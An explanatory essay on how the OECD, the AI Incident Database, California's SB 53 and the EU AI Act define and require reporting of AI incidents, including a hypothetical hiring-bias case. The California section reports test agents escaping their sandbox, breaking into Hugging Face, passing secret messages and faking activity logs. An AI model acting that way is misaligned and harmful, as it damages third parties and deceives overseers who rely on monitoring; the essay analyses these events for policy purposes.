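# What should count as an AI incident: catastrophic thresholds and everyday harms

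## What an incident definition decides, and the OECD's terms

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or plays a part in it. Regulators, companies and researchers collect reports of these events to learn what went wrong and prevent a repeat, much as aviation authorities do with crashes. They disagree about which events to include. Some want a short list of grave events, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Others want a record of everyday harms, such as software unlawfully rejecting a job application, a fake nude image of a schoolgirl, or a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a wider public debate that is often split in the same way, between long-range catastrophe and present harm. The split carries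 over into policy design, where *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found proposals with different and sometimes conflicting goals.

If an event falls outside a legal definition, nobody has to report it under that law, and it may never enter the statistics. Existing definitions differ widely. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the European Union's AI Act, serious harm to one person's health can qualify as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that develops shared policy standards, uses a broader definition than either.

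### Five terms and four kinds of harm

Perset and Aranda (2024) reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before setting out the OECD's terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The term *AI incident* covers any circumstance, single event or chain of events in which one or more AI systems, through their development, use or malfunction, lead directly or indirectly to any of four kinds of harm. The definition of a *serious AI incident* has the same structure but sets a higher threshold for each kind of harm.

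| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people | A person's death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management and operation |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or a breach of legal obligations intended to protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | A serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of those obligations |
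| Property, communities, the environment | Harm to any of them | Serious harm to any of them |

An *AI disaster* is a serious AI incident that disrupts how a community or a society functions and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The other two terms concern harm that has not happened. An *AI hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A *serious AI hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster.

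The notes accompanying the definitions make them broader than they look. Psychological harm and harm to mental health count as harm to health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation fall under rights, and financial loss falls under property. Misuse counts, whether intentional or not. Harm can also occur before a system is released, since a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Neither the definitions nor the notes set a minimum number of victims or sum of money.

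The vocabulary lacks a test of seriousness. Perset and Aranda call seriousness dependent on context, let each jurisdiction define it differently, and leave it for further discussion. The table gives only two firm markers. A single death is enough under health, and disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible as well as serious. On a literal reading, a week-long blackout that engineers then repair would qualify only under another heading, for instance because people died. The notes do allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which matters for harms that look minor individually.

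Each jurisdiction also chooses which incidents and hazards to address. A government could adopt all five terms and collect reports only of disasters. That flexibility presumably made agreement easier, but two countries using the same terms may produce figures that aren't comparable.

### How severe, and whether it happened

People arguing about how to define an AI incident often conflate two choices: how severe the harm must be, and whether it must have happened or need only have been possible.

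Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions. On Monday the system approves ten times the safe dose of a heart drug, and a nurse notices before giving it. On Tuesday the system approves an allergy pill that leaves a patient drowsy for the afternoon. A rule covering every event that killed someone, or could have, would include only the first error. A rule covering every injury that a patient actually suffered would include only the second, although the hospital probably has more to learn from the first. It therefore makes little sense to call either rule simply "broad" or "narrow".

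In the OECD's terms, Tuesday's event is an AI incident. Monday's is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, and this one is a serious AI hazard because the dose could have killed. Someone who wants to list only grave events can therefore still include near misses, and someone who wants to record everyday harms can just as reasonably exclude them.

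### Four questions to put to a definition

Severity is not the only thing on which definitions differ. Four questions bring the differences out.

1. What kind of event counts, and how severe must it be? Both choices from the hospital example belong here, along with the list of harms.
2. Which AI systems does the definition cover? The OECD covers all of them. Its definition of an AI system takes in any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so a program that ranks job applicants qualifies as readily as the most advanced chatbot. A law may instead cover only the largest models, or only systems in certain lines of work.
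3. What link must there be between the system and the harm? "Directly or indirectly", the OECD's phrase, is generous. A stricter rule could require proof that the system caused the harm, which is difficult whenever a person made a decision in between.
4. Who knows of the event, and who may report it? The company that built or runs a system usually holds the logs. The person whom it harmed may not know that software had anything to do with it. A reporting duty that falls on someone who never learns of the event will produce no reports, however wide the definition.

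The OECD's five definitions answer the first three questions, although they are loose about severity. Answering the fourth requires looking at how the OECD uses its terms.

### The OECD's monitor and its reporting form

The main use of the OECD's terms so far is a public website that collects incidents and hazards from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. For events that touch on AI, a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, the severity and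 the people affected. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards with entries up to September 14, 2026, and about 19,660 with entries up to December 5, an increase of roughly 25 a day.

That total counts speeches and product plans alongside injuries. The entries from early December include a student in South Korea who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI (an incident), a warning about catastrophic AI risks from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service (a hazard) and a report that covered Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot (also a hazard). The labels also do not always follow the OECD's own definitions. In Taiwan a fraudster used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for money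 towards a supposed funeral, and bank staff and police stepped in before the man lost anything. The monitor lists this as an incident, although under the OECD's definitions it is a near miss and therefore a hazard.

The second use is a standard form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, cut a pool of 88 possible criteria down to 29, of which seven are mandatory:

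- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The form is meant to work in both voluntary and compulsory schemes, alongside national rules, and to let anyone report, including government officials, campaigners, the developer's employees, users and affected people. It offers several answers for how the system is linked to the harm, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

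Submitters can leave out the name of the system, the organisation behind it and the date. This helps a person who knows that a machine turned them down but doesn't know whose it was, although they may struggle to provide the required supporting material. Submitters also choose the severity, from "hazard" up to "disaster". There is no agreed test of seriousness, so two people could grade the same event differently.

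The question is partly theoretical for now, because the monitor still relies on news reports. In its 2025 framework, the OECD promised to let anyone submit reports to the monitor, but in early December 2026 it still described that process as under development.

### A database that takes submissions

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, already accepts reports from the public. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the editors' own definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm does not have to be catastrophic. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that lawyers had to correct may qualify, but ordinary annoyance or a service outage does not. The editors assess causation by asking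 whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system.

"Near harm" here means a near miss in which something independent of the system prevented the harm. The editors count it as an incident when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Their guide also gives an example very close to the Taiwanese case, in which a bank employee interrupts a voice-cloning scam, and classifies it as near harm and therefore an incident. Two people who had worked on the database, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, belonged to the OECD group behind the 2024 definitions, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute, where both worked. The database and the OECD still classify the same near miss differently.

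The incident list excludes warnings and forecasts without an event. It also excludes studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases, and the editors file these studies separately as "issues". The rule is sensible for an archive of events, but it keeps harms that show up only in statistics off the incident list.

By mid-November 2026 the database's incident numbers had reached 1828, less than a tenth of the OECD's total. Human editing and the OECD's inclusion of hazards each explain part of the gap. The database's rate of growth is also a poor guide to how much harm AI does. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers for May to July, and explains that clusters among them partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, after reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, the editors searched back through the local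 press and added a batch of Kosovan incidents.

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to do so when in doubt. But its list of contributors credits 902 new incidents to Atherton, the lead editor, and 156 to all anonymous submitters combined. A submission also needs a source that the public can read, so a person with a grievance but no documentation will find it hard to get it listed. Atherton and McGregor prefer regulators' notices, court filings and independent journalism. They rank firsthand social media posts last, and accept one when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

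### What the news leaves out

Both collections therefore depend heavily on what somebody has already made public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, lists among its limitations that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The Kosovo search illustrates the language problem, because local outlets had covered those events all along. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026, Atherton writes that the record is always a fraction of an unreported or under-reported reality.

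Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events over chronic and diffuse ones. The 148 incidents from May to July fit that description, though such a sample is limited evidence. Of these, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and five concerned employment, pricing and profiling combined. A journalist can examine a deepfake video, but a job applicant who gets a low score from a hiring program usually has no evidence to show.

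Even when the press covers an incident, the coverage may lack detail. Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database. In 112 cases, they could not assign any category of harm to the individual child from the available reporting.

Entries also don't represent equal amounts of harm. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, while another covers a bus that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. Trends are even harder to interpret. TIME reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the rise to greater media attention. Meanwhile, incidents and hazards on the OECD's monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines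 how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often a given use causes harm, so a rise in the count could come from any of the three.

The largest gap may be in incidents known only inside the companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when developers keep incident reports to themselves, outsiders cannot analyse the causes or hold anyone to account. Journalists can cover such incidents only if a company discloses them, an employee talks or a victim finds out. A legal duty to report is one of the few ways to learn about the rest.

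## California's catastrophic thresholds and the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face

California created such a duty on January 1, 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. The law applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI is one of them, and within seven months, AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A state official concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

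### What a developer has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
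- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Act excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside foundation models. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

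The threshold also requires a "single incident", so 51 deaths in 51 separate incidents would not reach it, whereas the OECD lets smaller incidents add up to a serious one. The condition about human oversight could exclude some cyberattacks too. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a legislative hearing on August 10, quotes Kyla Guru, a manager at the AI developer Anthropic, on a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. If people meaningfully supervised such a campaign, it might not count as a listed cyberattack, however much damage it did.

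Developers do not have to report every catastrophic risk as an incident. They have to report *critical safety incidents*, of which there are four kinds:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
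3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies only to catastrophic harm. Compromised weights and loss of control count if even one person is injured. Deception counts without any injury or damage, so it is the only category that can include a near miss.

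Even legislators have blurred these differences. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, described loss of control as having to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars. The hearing's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), summarised the duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, but omitted deception.

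### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES includes the date, a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend the report later.

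The public will see little of this, because the reporting section, as published on the legal reference site Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If there are only a few incidents, the yearly report may reveal very little.

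### How the definition narrowed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out a July 2025 draft of the bill, which covered more than the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed about two months later.

| | July 2025 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
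| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Compromised weights | Any unauthorised access, change or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

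Halving the required number of victims widened the definition, but the other changes in the table narrowed it. In a second analysis, from September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns. One amendment limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025) linked the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

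The effect is clearest for stolen weights. The July draft required a developer to report the theft itself, but the final Act's compromised-weights category does not apply until someone is hurt. By then, the thief may have had the model for months.

### The case for a high threshold

The Legislature wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems without burdening smaller companies. A working group that Newsom convened had also advised policymakers to focus on dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee's September analysis applied that test to the listed conduct. For example, a search engine can point someone to the deadliest known pathogens, but a frontier model could guide them in making a new one.

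In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the risk assessments that large developers must send to Cal OES.

Another argument, a practical one, is that Cal OES has to review every incident report a developer files, and too many minor reports could delay its response to an emergency.

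These are good reasons to have a limit, but weaker reasons to wait for an injury. The form is brief, and developers can correct it as they learn more. Leaks are a problem of storage and access, which the state has to solve wherever it sets the threshold. The Legislature's findings also describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but under three of the four categories, the government may learn of a capability only after it has hurt someone.

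### The attack and the four categories

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that about 700 agents took part. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

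None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury, which rules out the categories for compromised weights and loss of control. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told the August hearing that loss of control has "technical and legal meanings" and that he could not classify the attack before the investigation ended.

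The agents' conduct is a closer fit for catastrophic harm, because they evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. But on the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the casualties or damage exceed the Act's thresholds, and nothing reported about the attack comes near them.

The attack arguably fits the deception category. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with another research group, Redwood Research. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

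The Act excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's account, which says the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and the same KQED article notes that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that cover their tracks while attacking a real company seem to show some of the abilities that a catastrophic cyberattack would need. Lindsay called the attack a real-world example of AI carrying out a whole cyberattack autonomously. But he also stressed that OpenAI had been testing an unusually persistent internal model with reduced safeguards, and that these conditions did not represent normal use. Because the Act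 gives no baseline for measuring the increase, a developer could decide in good faith that the attack did not meet this standard, and a regulator could reasonably disagree.

### What the state said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the outlet that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Neither statement addresses deception. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so the best evidence on deception was not yet public.

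Bauer-Kahan complained of "gaping holes" in the law, because the state might not receive the information it needed about a very significant cyberattack that did less than $1 billion in damage. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit in November that blamed OpenAI's lack of safeguards for the attack. On Cal OES's reading of the law, however, OpenAI never had to report it.

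Voluntary disclosure partly filled the gap. OpenAI published an account of the attack and told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three previously missed cases of its models getting into real organisations' systems. This is probably the best argument for sharing such incidents more widely.

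It is less persuasive as an argument for leaving disclosure voluntary. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often other developers have had similar incidents and kept quiet. Guru also told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the Act's computing threshold was too high. Changing only the list of incidents would not bring a smaller model under the mandatory rules.

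### Proposals to widen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was criticising Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier and broader Wiener bill that he believed would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed. Wiener also joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in calling for a safety pact among AI companies (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

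OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but now wanted it strengthened. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes its request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that the amendments would mean stronger cybersecurity and compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to look for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. One expert suggested that the new rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

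On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. He asked how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent attacks, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting report, which came out in November. The report recommends wider incident reporting and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The summary does not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report.

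*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy while AI changes quickly. A threshold that excluded one of the most informative incidents of the law's first year seems poorly suited to that purpose.

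As their sponsors describe them, these proposals would extend reporting to events that could have caused severe harm but did not, such as a model escaping and attacking a company without causing a disaster. Developers would still not have to report a discriminatory rejection or one user's self-harm. The governor's summary refers to separate California laws on children and companion chatbots, on workers, and on deepfakes.

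### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*. In September 2025, before New York's governor had decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, the California committee found that the bill defined risks and critical incidents similarly to SB 53 but gave developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the RAISE Act, with its 72-hour deadline, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027.

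A shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the definition. If a state copies California's harm requirements, its officials may hear of a catastrophe 12 days sooner but still never receive a mandatory report of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### Who could have reported it

Developers and members of the public can file a report confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but they have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. The yearly summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it omits any report from the public that officials set aside.

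Hugging Face had more to go on than most outsiders because it could study the intrusion into its own systems, and by July 16 it had publicly described the attacker as an AI agent. But it had stopped the attack before OpenAI identified the source. Only OpenAI had the full records of what the agents did inside its test environment, including any attempts to deceive its monitoring. It also knew what the evaluation was for, which safeguards it had turned off and how much computing power had gone into each model. A victim could therefore prove the break-in without being able to show that it met the legal definition.

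The outside investigators depended on OpenAI too. Mission Local reports that the company limited METR and Redwood to an 18-day period ending on July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

An employee might have come forward, and the Act protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But a company doesn't violate the Act by failing to report an event below the threshold, so the employee would have to argue that there was such a danger. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, which leaves out external testers and auditors.

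Under the OECD's definitions, the attack was an AI incident because it harmed another company's property. It was arguably also a serious AI hazard because similar agents could plausibly do far greater damage.

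## The EU's serious incident and discrimination in hiring

The European Union's AI Act covers some events that affect a single person and cause no physical damage. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
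- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but the OECD requires a *serious* violation of rights and the Act omits that word. EU law forbids employers to reject people because of their ethnic origin. On a literal reading, a biased hiring program could therefore cause a serious incident by discriminating against one applicant. Indirect causation is enough, so this would hold even if a human recruiter sent the rejection. Near misses do not qualify, because the harm must have happened.

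### Who reports, and how fast

Article 73 requires *providers* of *high-risk AI systems* to report serious incidents. A provider develops a system or puts it on the market, while a deployer, such as an employer, uses it in its own work. High-risk systems are used in listed sensitive areas or as safety components of products. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example.

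The provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national body that polices products on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the time limits for reporting, which start when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
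| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A *widespread infringement* is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

Within these time limits, a provider has to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. A provider that retrained a biased ranking model without telling them first could therefore break this rule, even if the new version was fairer.

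The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that enforce those rights.

### How the Commission reads the definition

The Commission published its draft on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7. Its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the draft as a working document that does not prejudge the final decision. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

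The draft defines a *malfunction* as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. This definition fits hiring programs awkwardly, because a program trained to imitate a company's biased past choices may work exactly as intended. But the draft also plays down the distinction between an incident and a malfunction, and lists misclassification and unexpected behaviour as examples of either. Its hiring examples do not require any technical fault apart from the discrimination.

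The draft's test for causation is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the incident or malfunction. One of its examples of an indirect link is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, at an organisation that pursues only applications that pass this first check. Another is a faulty medical image analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The link must arise from the system's intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes unexpected user errors.

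The draft sets a much higher bar for reporting rights infringements. Providers would have to report an infringement only if it interferes significantly with rights in the Charter, the EU's bill of rights, and does so "on a large scale". Neither condition is in the third item of Article 3(49). The Commission argues that without them, authorities could receive many reports that need no action. It also argues that the rights item needs a narrow reading because the duty to report applies only to serious incidents.

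The filter is understandable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's first stated aim, an early warning system for harmful patterns, because it may let providers wait to report discrimination until it has reached a large scale. The draft also gives no number for "large scale". In its questionnaire, the Commission asked respondents for examples on either side of the threshold, which suggests that it had not decided where to set it. A court could still interpret Article 3(49) more broadly than the Commission does in its guidance.

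### A hiring system, step by step

Suppose that in March 2028 an employer receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from members of one ethnic group. It ranks the applicants with software that another company first put on the market that January, and its recruiters interview the top 100. Only four of those belong to the group, so the interview rate is 2% for the group and 12% for everyone else. At equal rates, the group would have had 20 interviews.

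The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the two sets of applicants might differ in relevant experience. The provider could check by resubmitting the same CVs, changing only the names and other signs of ethnicity. If the altered CVs rise in the ranking, the software is treating people differently because of their ethnicity, and an employer that relies on it has very probably breached EU equality law.

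The system in the Commission's example discards candidates, while this one only ranks them lower. The effect is the same here because the recruiters never open an application below the top 100. If they read all 1,000 and treated the ranking as one opinion among several, the causal link between the software and the harm would be weaker.

The definition of the harm also matters. Of the 196 group members without an interview, about 16 would have had one if interview rates had been equal, so each had on average an 8% chance of having missed an interview because of bias. Almost none of them could show that they would probably have been invited. But Article 3(49) covers a breach of obligations, and the breach is arguably the unequal treatment itself, which the whole group suffered.

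On the Act's wording, the pattern could become an incident as soon as the software marks down the first applicant, although nobody could detect it then. Under the draft, the pattern also has to reach a large scale. The draft lists a recruitment system that "excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender" as a sufficiently large infringement, without setting a minimum number of candidates. That may mean any such system qualifies, since it applies the same bias to everyone it screens. A provider could equally argue that 200 applicants at one employer are too few.

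A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern of discrimination. The employer can compare all 1,000 decisions, but it may not hold data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets deployers process such data when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but expressly does not require them to. The software's provider is better placed, because it must have practices for detecting bias and may be able to compare results across many employers. An outside auditor could run the same tests, but only with access to the software or its results.

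Suppose an applicant complains to the employer on March 1, and on March 10 the employer finds the gap and concludes that it has identified a serious incident. At that point, it must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's duties.

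The provider receives the message on March 11 and confirms the bias on March 20. If it became aware of the serious incident when it read the message, its report is due by March 26. If it became aware only when its own test confirmed the bias, the report is due by April 4. The draft does not define awareness. These dates are outer limits, because the provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link reasonably likely. But the reporting period may never start for a provider that has never compared the groups and hears from nobody who has.

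If the software disadvantaged the same group in three member states at once, the two-day limit might apply instead. The draft's examples of shared interests are public health, the environment and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether equal treatment in hiring counts as one.

### Why the duty does not yet reach hiring software

The example is set in 2028 because the Digital Omnibus regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including hiring systems, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, such as a lift or a toy, the new date is August 2, 2028.

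The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. The *Article 73* page on the legal reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2, 2026, as the article's starting date. Article 73 is most likely in force but has nothing to apply to yet, because the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A strict reader might still conclude that providers already have to report.

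Many systems may remain exempt from the reporting duty even after 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring program in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026, and its provider might never have to report a serious incident involving it. The exemption is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have to comply by August 2, 2030.

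Other EU laws narrow the reporting duty too. Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices report only rights infringements, because separate rules cover injuries. Providers would probably report the draft's own example of the misread medical image under those rules.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, now has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms. A company that sold a hiring tool based on its own chatbot model would report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

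### The separate duty for the most capable models

Article 55 creates a second reporting duty, for providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists August 2, 2025, as this part's starting date, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

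Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so it does not translate neatly to models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers show compliance, fills in the details. As published in July 2025, it asks for a first report within these limits:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights
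- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations

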